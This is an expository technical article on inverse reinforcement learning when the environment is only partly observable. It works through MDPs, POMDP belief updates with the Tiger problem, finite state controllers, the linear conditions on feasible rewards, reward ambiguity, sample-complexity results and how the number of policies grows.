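# Why rewards are harder to learn when the environment is only partly observable

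## Learning a reward from an agent that cannot see the whole state

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out, from an agent's behaviour, which reward function the agent is pursuing.

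People infer rewards from behaviour for different reasons. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) treat IRL mainly as a way to describe decision makers, for instance to learn what clinicians were aiming for when they chose treatments. Engineers more often want a machine that can do the task. For them, learning a reward function has an advantage over copying the behaviour, because the reward function may carry over to a similar task in which the copied behaviour would fail.

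Most early IRL methods assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment at every step, but real agents seldom do. A doctor has to infer the disease from symptoms and test results. A robot that sees only a stretch of corridor has to infer which floor it is on.

### The task

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning. An observer must determine the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. There would be little reason to list the sensory inputs separately if every agent saw the full state, so Russell's wording arguably left room from the start for an agent that sees only part of it.

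Most algorithms of the next ten years did not handle agents that cannot see the whole state. Choi and Kim (2011) addressed this case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, which extends their 2009 conference paper. In their version of the problem, the observer has a complete model of the environment except for the reward, and also knows the policy of an expert, the agent whose behaviour is under study. The observer must find a reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Usually many reward functions meet this condition, whether or not the state is visible. The expert may see the state poorly, but Choi and Kim require it to act optimally given what it observes.

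Choi and Kim treat two versions of the problem. In the first, the observer has the expert's complete policy, and in the second, the observer has only records of what the expert observed and did. They use spoken dialogue systems to show that the first version can arise in practice, since human experts may already have engineered a good dialogue policy without ever stating the reward that it maximises. Developers can estimate how users behave, and how often the speech recogniser errs, by counting events in recorded conversations. They cannot estimate the reward this way, because it has to balance the value of a successful conversation against the penalties for a failed one and for asking another question. In practice, Choi and Kim report, developers adjusted the reward by hand until the system behaved as they wanted.

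### When the agent sees the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the agent always sees the current state. It consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $R(s,a)$ is what the agent receives immediately for taking $a$ in $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

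The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that this is equivalent to ending the run with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the run has a one-in-four chance of ending at each step, so an agent that loses 1 per step until then has an expected total loss of 4.

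A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it can simply name an action for each state. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards from following it, and satisfies

$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^\pi(s').$$

That is one linear equation per state, so for a known reward and policy, solving a small linear system gives the values. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds at any state. Finding an optimal policy for a known reward is the forward problem, and IRL is its inverse.

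### When the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the state. Instead, the agent receives an observation $z$ from a finite set $Z$. The observation function $O(s',a,z)$ is the probability of observing $z$ after taking action $a$ and reaching state $s'$. The model also needs a starting distribution $b_0$ over states, because the agent does not know which state it starts in.

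The standard small example is the Tiger problem, which Choi and Kim take from Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman's *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can open either door or listen. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. Opening the prize door gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Choi and Kim set the discount factor at 0.75. MIT's lecture slides *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains* (2023) add that each door is equally likely to hide the tiger at the start, and that the tiger stays where it is until the agent opens a door.

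An agent that reacted only to its latest observation would do badly here, because it would treat a roar on the left the same whether it was the first such roar or the third. In *Uncertain Learning Agents*, Russell called partial observability perhaps the primary reason why intelligent agents need memory at all. The most literal memory is the history, the full list of actions taken and observations received, and a POMDP policy in its general form maps histories to actions. Tiger has three actions and two observations, which give six possible action–observation pairs at each step and about 60 million possible histories after ten steps.

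### Beliefs

The way out is to keep a running estimate in place of the list. A belief $b$ is the agent's probability distribution over the possible current states, given what it has done and observed, and $b(s)$ is the probability it assigns to state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $z$ the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,z)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(z \mid b,a)}.$$

The sum over $s$ predicts how likely the agent was to land in $s'$ before it observed $z$. Multiplying by $O(s',a,z)$ gives more weight to states in which the agent was likely to observe $z$. The denominator is the numerator summed over all $s'$, which makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The whole update is Bayes' rule applied to the predicted probabilities.

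In Tiger, the belief can be written as one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left, which starts at 0.5. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. After one roar from the left, the numerators are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for "left" and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for "right", and dividing the first by their sum gives a belief of 0.85. After a second roar from the left, the numerators are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the belief rises to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If the second roar had come from the right instead, the numerators would have been equal and the belief would have returned to 0.5.

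When actions change the state, the agent also needs the prediction step to update its belief. Kaelbling and colleagues use a corridor of four squares with the goal in the third, where the other three squares look identical. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way, and an agent that meets a wall stays put. The agent starts equally unsure among the three ordinary squares, then tries to move east twice and doesn't see the goal either time. The probability it assigns to being in the easternmost square rises from 0.333 to 0.450 to 0.736, because not seeing the goal is also evidence about its position.

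The agent can discard the history once it has the belief. The update uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. Because the environment is Markov, what happens next depends on the past only through the current state, so two histories that end in the same belief offer the same prospects under any later course of action. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore call the belief a sufficient statistic for the history. In Tiger, ten listens can produce 1,024 different sequences of roars, but these lead to only eleven beliefs, because only the surplus of left roars over right ones affects the belief.

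The argument holds only if the agent has the correct model. An agent that misjudges how reliable its hearing is would still compute a distribution, but the distribution would no longer match how often the tiger is actually on the left. In IRL, the observer needs the correct model too. Choi and Kim assume that the observer knows the transition and observation functions, so it can reconstruct the expert's beliefs from a record of the expert's actions and observations.

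Since the belief is all that the agent needs, a POMDP can be recast as an MDP whose states are beliefs. This is the belief-state MDP. Its reward is the average of the original reward over the states the agent might be in,

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a),$$

and its transitions follow the update formula, with the next belief depending on which observation arrives. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this reward may look strange, as though the agent earned something merely for believing itself in a good state. With a correct model the oddity disappears, because the belief then gives the true probabilities and $\rho$ is the true expected reward. In Tiger, opening the right-hand door has an expected immediate reward of −45 at belief 0.5, −6.5 at 0.85 and about +6.7 at 0.97. One roar is not enough to act on.

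The optimal value at each belief satisfies

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[\rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_z P(z \mid b,a)\,V^*(b^a_z)\Big],$$

where $b^a_z$ is the belief that follows action $a$ and observation $z$. This has the same form as the corresponding equation for an MDP, but it must hold on a continuum. Tiger's belief space, the set of all its beliefs, is the interval from 0 to 1. With three states it is a triangle, and with $n$ states a region of $n-1$ dimensions.

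The reward does not grow in the same way, because it is still a function of the underlying states and actions. To recover Tiger's reward, an observer has to find six numbers, one for each combination of action and tiger position, just as they would if the agent could see the tiger.

### Policies as finite graphs

A rule that assigns an action to every point of a continuum may be impossible to write down in full. For the version of the problem where the observer is given the expert's policy, Choi and Kim therefore represent that policy as a finite state controller. This is a graph in which each node $n$ specifies an action $\psi(n)$ and each observation $z$ leads to a next node $\eta(n,z)$. An agent running the controller takes the action at its current node, receives an observation and moves to the corresponding next node, without calculating any probabilities.

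The value of a controller depends on the node and on the true state together:

$$V(n,s) = R(s,\psi(n)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sum_{z} T(s,\psi(n),s')\,O(s',\psi(n),z)\,V(\eta(n,z),s').$$

Each pair of node and state has one linear equation. The agent does not know the state, so its expected value at node $n$ with belief $b$ is the average $V(n,b) = \sum_s b(s)\,V(n,s)$. It starts at the node with the highest average at $b_0$.

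Choi and Kim report an optimal controller with five nodes for Tiger. The calculations above suggest that it listens until one side is two roars ahead, then opens the other door. If the tiger then goes behind a random door and the agent starts again, the ten equations (for five nodes and two states) have the following solution.

| Node | Belief that the tiger is left | Action | Value if left | Value if right | Value at the belief |
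|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, or roars level | 0.50 | Listen | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Left ahead by one | 0.85 | Listen | 6.52 | −10.85 | 3.91 |
| Right ahead by one | 0.15 | Listen | −10.85 | 6.52 | 3.91 |
| Left ahead by two | 0.97 | Open right | 11.45 | −98.55 | 8.13 |
| Right ahead by two | 0.03 | Open left | −98.55 | 11.45 | 8.13 |

The starting value of 1.93 matches Choi and Kim's figure for the optimal policy. In the fourth row, opening the right door earns 10 if the tiger is on the left, plus 0.75 × 1.93 for the fresh start, for a total of 11.45. If the tiger is on the right, the reward is −100 instead of 10, and the fresh start adds the same amount. Weighting the two totals by 0.97 and 0.03 gives 8.13.

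The inverse version of the Tiger problem reverses this calculation. The observer knows the doors, the 0.85 listening accuracy, the discount factor and the five-node policy graph, but not the rewards of −1, +10 and −100. The observer must find rewards that make this graph an optimal policy for the agent.

### Whose view is incomplete

The term "IRL under partial observability" covers several quite different problems, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) surveys side by side. When reading any paper in this area, it is useful to ask who lacks information and what that information is about.

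In Choi and Kim's problem, the expert cannot see the whole state. The observer knows the model and has either the expert's policy or a record of everything the expert observed and did, so it is no worse off than the expert. In the Tiger problem, for example, the agent does not know where the tiger is, and the observer hears every roar the agent hears.

In other work, the observer is missing information about what the expert does or sees. Osa and colleagues describe work by Bogert and Doshi in which a robot must learn the reward functions of patrolling robots to plan a route around them, while objects block its view of part of the patrol. Benac and colleagues study a problem common in medical data, where the decision maker saw something that was not recorded. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else,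 but the dataset omits blood pressure. A standard IRL method may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time, when in fact every doctor may have chosen well. Benac and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing this with partial observation, where neither the decision maker nor the researcher sees part of the state. The equivalent in the Tiger problem would be a transcript that omits the roars, so that the agent opens sometimes the left door and sometimes the right for no visible reason.

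Confusion is most likely when a POMDP appears but the hidden quantity is the reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a human and a robot work together, but only the human knows the reward. Osa and colleagues explain that finding the best joint behaviour amounts to solving a POMDP. The human may even accept a lower reward for a while to teach the robot more. The human in this model can have a perfect view of the physical surroundings, while the robot acts under uncertainty about what the human wants.

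Choi and Kim argue that when an expert cannot see the state, guaranteeing that its policy is optimal would require comparing that policy with infinitely many others at every belief. They attribute this to beliefs taking the place of states, which makes policies and their values functions on a continuous space and is also why POMDPs are hard to solve.

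## Why the conditions on the reward are few when the state is visible

In an MDP, too, the expert's policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every starting point. Even a small problem involves a very large number of these comparisons, but nearly all of them follow from a few. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) can therefore use a short list of linear inequalities to describe which reward functions make a given policy optimal.

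### Changing one action at a time

Suppose an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ once and follows a policy $\pi$ from then on. Its expected discounted reward is the Q-value

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^\pi(s').$$

If $a$ is the action that $\pi$ would have chosen anyway, this is just $V^\pi(s)$. Ng and Russell's condition is that the expert's policy $\pi_E$ is optimal exactly when

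$$Q^{\pi_E}(s,\pi_E(s)) \ge Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

If a single departure from the expert's policy gave more reward, that policy would not be optimal. It is less obvious that the policy must be optimal when no single departure gives more reward, since a rival policy might change the action in several states at once and do better even though no single change would.

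In an MDP, a rival policy cannot beat the expert's if following it for one step from any state and then returning to the expert's policy gains nothing. Suppose the agent follows the rival for two steps before returning. The second step begins in some state, and from there one step of the rival followed by the expert's policy earns no more than the expert's policy alone. Two steps of the rival are therefore worth no more than one, which is worth no more than none. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps $n$. What the agent earns after returning to the expert's policy is weighted by $\gamma^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so following the rival forever gains nothing either. Policy improvement, the core of a standard method for solving MDPs, uses the same fact. It changes the action in states where a single change would increase the expected return, and stops when there are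 none.

Choi and Kim restate the condition in matrix form:

$$R^{\pi} - R^{a} + \gamma\,(T^{\pi} - T^{a})(I - \gamma T^{\pi})^{-1} R^{\pi} \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $\pi$ is the expert's policy. $R^\pi$ lists the immediate reward in each state for the expert's action, and $R^a$ lists it for action $a$. $T^\pi$ and $T^a$ are the corresponding matrices of transition probabilities between states, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\succeq 0$ means that every entry is at least zero. The inverse equals $I + \gamma T^\pi + \gamma^2 (T^\pi)^2 + \dots$, so its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ by an expert who starts in $s$. Multiplying the inverse by $R^\pi$ gives the values $V^\pi$. The first two terms are what the expert's action gains immediately over $a$, and the rest is what it gains later by leading to better states.

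The observer knows the transitions, the discount factor and the expert's policy, so every matrix here is fixed. The unknown rewards are only multiplied by constants and added together, so each row is a linear inequality in those rewards. The forward problem is not linear in the rewards because the best policy depends on them, which introduces a maximum over actions.

### Two states and four policies

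Suppose an environment has two states, with a reward of $x$ for each step in state 1 and $y$ for each step in state 2. The actions are "stay" and "switch", which always work, and the discount factor is 0.5. The expert switches from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. When the reward depends only on the state, as in the proof Oh presents in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the immediate rewards cancel when we compare the two actions in a given state, so only the next states matter.

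From state 2 the expert earns $y + 0.5y + 0.25y + \dots = 2y$. From state 1 it earns $x$ and then half of $2y$, for a total of $x + y$. The table lists these returns alongside those of the other three deterministic policies.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (expert) | Stay (expert) | $x + y$ | $2y$ |
| Stay | Stay | $2x$ | $2y$ |
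| Switch | Switch | $(4x + 2y)/3$ | $(2x + 4y)/3$ |
| Stay | Switch | $2x$ | $x + y$ |

Comparing the expert's row with the other three gives six inequalities. One, $2y \ge 2y$, is always true, and the other five simplify to $y \ge x$.

Ng and Russell's condition needs only two comparisons, one for each state. In state 1, staying once and then following the expert earns $x + 0.5(x + y)$. The expert earns $x + y$, which is at least as much when $y \ge x$. In state 2, switching once and then following the expert earns $y + 0.5(x + y)$. The expert earns $2y$, which is also at least as much when $y \ge x$.

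### Why the number of policies does not matter

The conditions are few because they compare actions one step at a time. Comparing whole policies would take far more conditions, even though an MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. A 5×5 grid with four actions in each cell has $4^{25}$ of them, about $10^{15}$. IISc's *Lecture 23*, a set of slides from the Indian Institute of Science, states optimality as a comparison with every policy. These comparisons are also linear in the reward, but no computer could work through a linear program with that many constraints. The one-step version needs three inequalities per cell, one for each action the expert does not take, for a total of 75. On a 10×10 grid, the number of policies rises to about $10^{60}$ and the number of inequalities to 300.

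The grid also has infinitely many policies that choose actions at random, with any probabilities, or based on everything that has happened so far. The argument about following a rival for $n$ steps covers these policies unchanged, because at each step the rival still takes some action in some state. If no action in that state is worth more than the expert's, then no random mixture of actions is either, since an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. What the agent remembers may affect which action it chooses, but not what that action is worth.

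The list of conditions on the reward is short because a departure from the expert's policy can begin in only 25 states, with three alternative actions in each. So having infinitely many rival policies does not by itself make a reward hard to find.

### Too many rewards fit

The problem in an MDP is that too many rewards satisfy the inequalities. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies them all because it makes every policy worth the same. Doubling a reward that fits also gives another that fits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

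Reward shaping produces less obvious alternatives. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and replace the reward with

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi$ of the starting state. This shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In the two-state example with $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, setting $\Phi$ to 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2 gives a reward of 0 for staying in state 1, +2 for switching out of it, −1 for staying in state 2 and −3 for switching out of it. The best policy is still to go to state 2 and stay there, even though the agent now gets a negative reward for each step it stays.

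Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that generates every feasible reward, meaning every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. They state it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In the discounted notation used here it is

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s') - A(s,a).$$

$V$ can be any function of the state, and it is the value of the expert's policy. $A$ is the loss from taking the wrong action once, so it is zero for the expert's actions and can be any non-negative number for the others. For the 5×5 grid, the observer can freely choose 25 values and 75 non-negative losses. These 100 numbers match the number of entries in the reward, so the 75 inequalities leave a region with the full 100 dimensions.

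The formula also gives one solution without any computation. If $V$ is zero and every loss is 1, the reward is 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other. A footnote in *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) uses this reward to prove that at least one can always be found. It is useless as an account of the expert's goals because it only restates the policy, and an agent maximising it in a changed environment would repeat the old actions. This construction also requires the expert's action to depend only on the state. In the Tiger problem, when the tiger is on the left, the expert sometimes listens and sometimes opens the right-hand door, so no reward on states and actions can simply label the expert's choice as the correct one.

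### Choosing one reward

To get a single answer, the observer has to add a preference. Choi and Kim give a version of Ng and Russell's linear program that maximises

$$\sum_s \sum_{a \ne \pi_E(s)} \big[Q^{\pi_E}(s,\pi_E(s)) - Q^{\pi_E}(s,a)\big] - \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$$

subject to the one-step inequalities and a limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of every reward. The sum adds up the margins by which the expert's action beats the others, so the program favours rewards under which the expert's choices are clearly best. $\lVert R \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. Penalising it, with a weight $\lambda$ that the observer chooses, favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most places. Without the limit $R_{\max}$ the program could have no maximum, because doubling a reward doubles its margins.

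Choi and Kim change one detail of Ng and Russell's original method by maximising the sum of margins instead of the smallest margin. They found the smallest margin less successful because it can fail when there are several optimal policies. If a second action is always exactly as good as the expert's, the smallest margin is zero whatever the reward, so maximising it has no effect.

In the two-state example each state has a margin of $0.5(y - x)$, so the program maximises $(y - x) - \lambda(|x| + |y|)$. For any $\lambda$ below 1, the solution is $y = R_{\max}$ and $x = -R_{\max}$. For any $\lambda$ above 1, both are zero. The expert's behaviour is the same in both cases, and only the observer's choice of $\lambda$ differs. It is reasonable to prefer large margins and sparse rewards, but these preferences are not evidence about what the expert wanted.

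Resolving the ambiguity requires more evidence. Cao and colleagues resolve it for problems with entropy regularisation, in which the agent earns a bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one, so the frequencies of its actions give information about how much better some actions are than others. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) lists other proposals, including watching the expert in several environments, watching several experts and asking people for further feedback, but notes that this extra information is not always available.

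### Rewards built from features

The inequalities compare policies at each state, so the list is short only when there are few states. If the state is a position and a speed, there are infinitely many states, and the observer can't write down a condition for each one even though the agent sees the state perfectly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the usual workaround, which is to sample some of the constraints, assume that the reward is a combination of a few known features, and penalise violations in case no such reward fits exactly.

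The assumption about features is

$$R(s,a) = \alpha_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \alpha_d\phi_d(s,a),$$

where the observer knows the features $\phi_i$ and must find the $d$ weights $\alpha_i$. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on it. They had tasks such as driving in mind, where people can name the things that matter but find it hard to say how to trade them off.

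Because the reward is linear in the features, so is the value of a policy. From a starting state $s_0$ it is $V^\pi(s_0) = \alpha^T\mu(\pi)$, where

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

is the list of feature expectations, the discounted amount of each feature that the policy collects on average. In the two-state example, let one feature mark state 1 and the other mark state 2, so that the weights are $x$ and $y$. Starting in state 1, the expert's feature expectations are (1, 1), and those of an agent that never leaves are (2, 0). Multiplying by the weights gives back the values $x + y$ and $2x$.

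Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same under every reward that these features can express. The observer can therefore match the expert's performance without learning the true weights. In the version that Choi and Kim describe, the algorithm computes the best policy for its current weights and adds it to a list. It then looks for new weights of limited size that give the expert the largest possible lead over every policy on the list. When this lead falls below a small threshold, some random mixture of the listed policies performs almost as well as the expert, whatever the true weights are.

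Each round adds only one rival policy, but the algorithm must solve a forward problem to find it. This takes little compute for an MDP with a moderate number of states, since algorithms can solve MDPs in polynomial time. Choi and Kim point out that the resulting policy performs close to the expert's, but the algorithm may not recover the reward that the expert was maximising. Such a policy may be enough for someone who wants a robot to drive, but not for someone who wants to know what a doctor was aiming at.

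### How much data the whole set requires

Much recent theory focuses on recovering the set of all feasible rewards rather than choosing one. It also does not assume that the observer knows the model, and instead analyzes how many samples the observer needs.

Metelli and colleagues study tasks that last $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between −1 and 1. The observer may try any action in any state at any step and see where it leads. An estimated set is accurate to within $\epsilon$ if every reward in it lies within $\epsilon$ of some truly feasible reward, and the other way round. Any algorithm that achieves this with probability at least $1 - \delta$ needs, on some problem of the given size, an average of at least

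$$\frac{1}{1024}\,\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{S}{5}\Big)$$

samples when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. With 25 states, four actions, 20 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 in 32, this comes to about 526,000. Sampling everything equally often matches the bound, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. An earlier result by Komanduru and Honorio, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), was of order $n \log n$ for $n$ states, but Metelli and colleagues note that it concerned picking out one reward from a finite collection.

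These numbers measure how many samples it takes to learn the environment. An observer who already knows the transitions and the expert's policy, as in Ng and Russell's problem, needs no samples. Observing additional, imperfect experts can shrink the feasible set, but estimating the set then takes more data than with a single expert, according to Poiani and colleagues in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024).

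Metelli and colleagues prove that if the observer allows every bounded reward, small errors in the estimated model cause only small errors in the set of feasible rewards. This fails under some common restrictions. In one of their examples, the reward depends only on the state, and the expert's action makes one of two outcomes very slightly more likely. If the estimated probability of that outcome falls just below one half, the rewards that seem to fit are those that favour the other outcome. In another example, requiring a fixed minimum margin leaves no feasible reward under the slightly wrong model. Using the margin as a tie-breaker therefore calls for caution when the model is estimated from data.

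With very many states, the feasible set becomes unlearnable in practice even under strong assumptions. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues show that an observer may have to sample the expert's action in all $S$ states even in linear MDPs, where known features determine both the rewards and the transitions. Their proof uses a one-step task with two actions and a single feature that marks the first action. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, any non-negative weight fits, but if the expert takes the second action in just one state, only the zero reward fits. An observer who has skipped a state can't tell which set is right.

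One proposal is to grade rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them. The grade is how far the expert's policy falls short of the best policy under that reward. In the proposal's example, an expert eats a muffin when cake is also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake is not feasible, and neither is a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake, but the shortfall is 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second. In linear MDPs, the number of samples the proposed algorithm needs to learn the transitions depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

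### Every state, or only the visited ones

Ng and Russell's condition requires the expert's action to be best in every state, including those the expert never enters. If the two-state expert instead stays wherever it is, optimality in state 1 requires $x \ge y$ and optimality in state 2 requires $y \ge x$, so only rewards with $x = y$ fit. But if the expert always starts in state 2, nobody ever sees what it would do in state 1. If we require only that it does as well as possible from its actual start, the only condition is $y \ge x$, which is much less restrictive.

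*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati et al.) argues for this weaker requirement when the purpose is to train an agent from the same starting point. It proves that the one-step inequalities then need to hold only in the states the expert visits. But each inequality must hold whatever the agent would do after leaving the expert's path, because the expert's unseen choices there may be poor.

Recordings alone may still not be enough to determine which rewards qualify, because they can't show where an action leads if nobody took it. Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute two sets, one of rewards that fit under every model consistent with the data and one of rewards that fit under at least one such model. The true set contains the first and is contained in the second.

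Allowing for every way of leaving the path sounds like a return to the long list of policies, but it is not. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write the weaker requirement as a small linear program. It has one extra unknown $v(s)$ per state, which must satisfy

$$v(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,v(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

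Any such $v$ is an upper bound on what any policy can earn. One further equation sets the expert's expected reward from the start equal to the average of $v$ over the starting states, so no policy can do better from there. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out the zero reward but still allows a constant one. If the expert may fall short of the optimum by a known amount, the equation becomes an inequality, and each additional imperfect demonstrator adds another inequality. For a single optimal expert on the 5×5 grid, the program has 25 extra unknowns, 100 inequalities and one equation, apart from the limits on the reward.

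## Counting the alternative policies when the state is hidden

A policy for the 5×5 grid is a list of 25 actions, one for each cell. An agent that cannot see which cell it is in cannot use such a list, so it has to choose actions based on its history. The number of policies grows much faster than the number of possible histories.

### Policy trees

Suppose the agent has $H$ decisions to make. If $H$ is 1, it picks one action. If $H$ is 2, it picks an action, receives an observation, and picks a second action that may depend on the observation. Kaelbling and colleagues draw such a plan as a policy tree with $H$ levels. The top node gives the first action, and each possible observation leads along its own branch to a node with the next action.

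With $|Z|$ possible observations, the first level has one node, the second has $|Z|$ and the third has $|Z|^2$. The whole tree has

$$1 + |Z| + \dots + |Z|^{H-1} = \frac{|Z|^H - 1}{|Z| - 1}$$

nodes. Each node can hold any of the $|A|$ actions, whatever the other nodes hold, so the number of different trees is $|A|$ raised to that power. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007), which gives both formulas, calls this number doubly exponential in the number of steps, because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

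Tiger has three actions and two observations, which gives these numbers:

| Decisions | Nodes in a tree | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 |

A tree for $H$ decisions consists of a first action and, for each observation, a tree for the remaining $H-1$ decisions. In Tiger, each extra decision therefore squares the number of trees and multiplies the result by three. With five decisions, there are about 600 trillion policies.

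If the agent could see the tiger, its policy would need only one entry for each combination of tiger position and step. Four decisions would take eight entries, which allow $3^8$, or 6,561, policies. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) makes the same comparison for the general case. The size of a policy grows in proportion to the number of steps when the state is visible, but when the state is hidden, each possible history of observations may require its own action. For ten decisions in Tiger, a policy needs 20 entries if the tiger is visible and 1,023 nodes if it is hidden. For one or two decisions, the visible version has more policies (9 and 81) than the hidden one, because the agent sees the tiger's position before it first acts.

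The count also depends on how a policy is defined. Choi and Kim define it as a map from histories of actions and observations, while a tree branches only on observations. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives a formula for the number of maps from action-observation histories. For two decisions in Tiger, there are 2,187 maps but only 27 trees. The additional maps differ only in what the agent would do after actions it never takes. For example, if it starts by listening, its plans for what to do after opening a door have no effect. The 2,187 maps therefore include each of the 27 ways of behaving 81 times.

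Someone who knows the rewards can discard most trees. Kaelbling and colleagues find that in the Tiger problem without discounting, only five of the 27 two-step trees are needed to act optimally from every belief. But which five depends on the rewards, which the observer in the inverse problem is still trying to find.

### When there is no last decision

In the version of Tiger that Choi and Kim use, the agent never stops, so a policy tree has no bottom level. There are infinitely many such trees, and the size of this infinite set matters here because some infinite sets are larger than others.

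To build a finite state controller with $N$ nodes, we choose an action for each node and a next node for each combination of node and observation. This gives $|A|^N N^{N|Z|}$ possibilities. For Tiger with five nodes there are about 2.4 billion, although many of them are the same graph with its nodes numbered differently. Because the number is finite for every $N$, a computer could list all controllers with one node, then all those with two, and so on, and would eventually reach any given controller. The set of finite state controllers is therefore countable. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) uses this kind of enumeration as a step in a proof.

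Arbitrary rules from histories to actions cannot all be put in a numbered list. Agents that ignore their observations are enough to show this, because their policies are infinite sequences of actions. Given any numbered list of such sequences, we can construct a new sequence whose first action differs from the first action of sequence 1, whose second action differs from the second action of sequence 2, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list, so the list was incomplete. The set of policies is therefore uncountable, even if we include only those that ignore observations.

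Most policies therefore have no finite description. A policy matters to an observer only if it could earn more reward than the expert's, so the observer needs to know whether the countable set of controllers always includes an optimal policy.

### How much memory an optimal policy needs

In an MDP, an optimal policy needs no memory. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, recall that solving a linear program yields an optimal policy that maps each state to a single action. This is true for every reward, so an observer can list a finite set of candidate policies before knowing anything about the reward. If the tiger were visible, that set would have nine members.

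Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses an example from Singh and colleagues to show how badly an agent without memory can do when the state is hidden. There are two states that look the same to the agent, and two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of 1, while the other leaves it where it is and gives a reward of −1. The rewarded action is different in each state. With a discount factor of 0.75, an agent that could see the state would earn a discounted total of 4. An agent that always takes the same action earns at best −2, and one that chooses by tossing a fair coin earns 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action and alternates earns at least 2.

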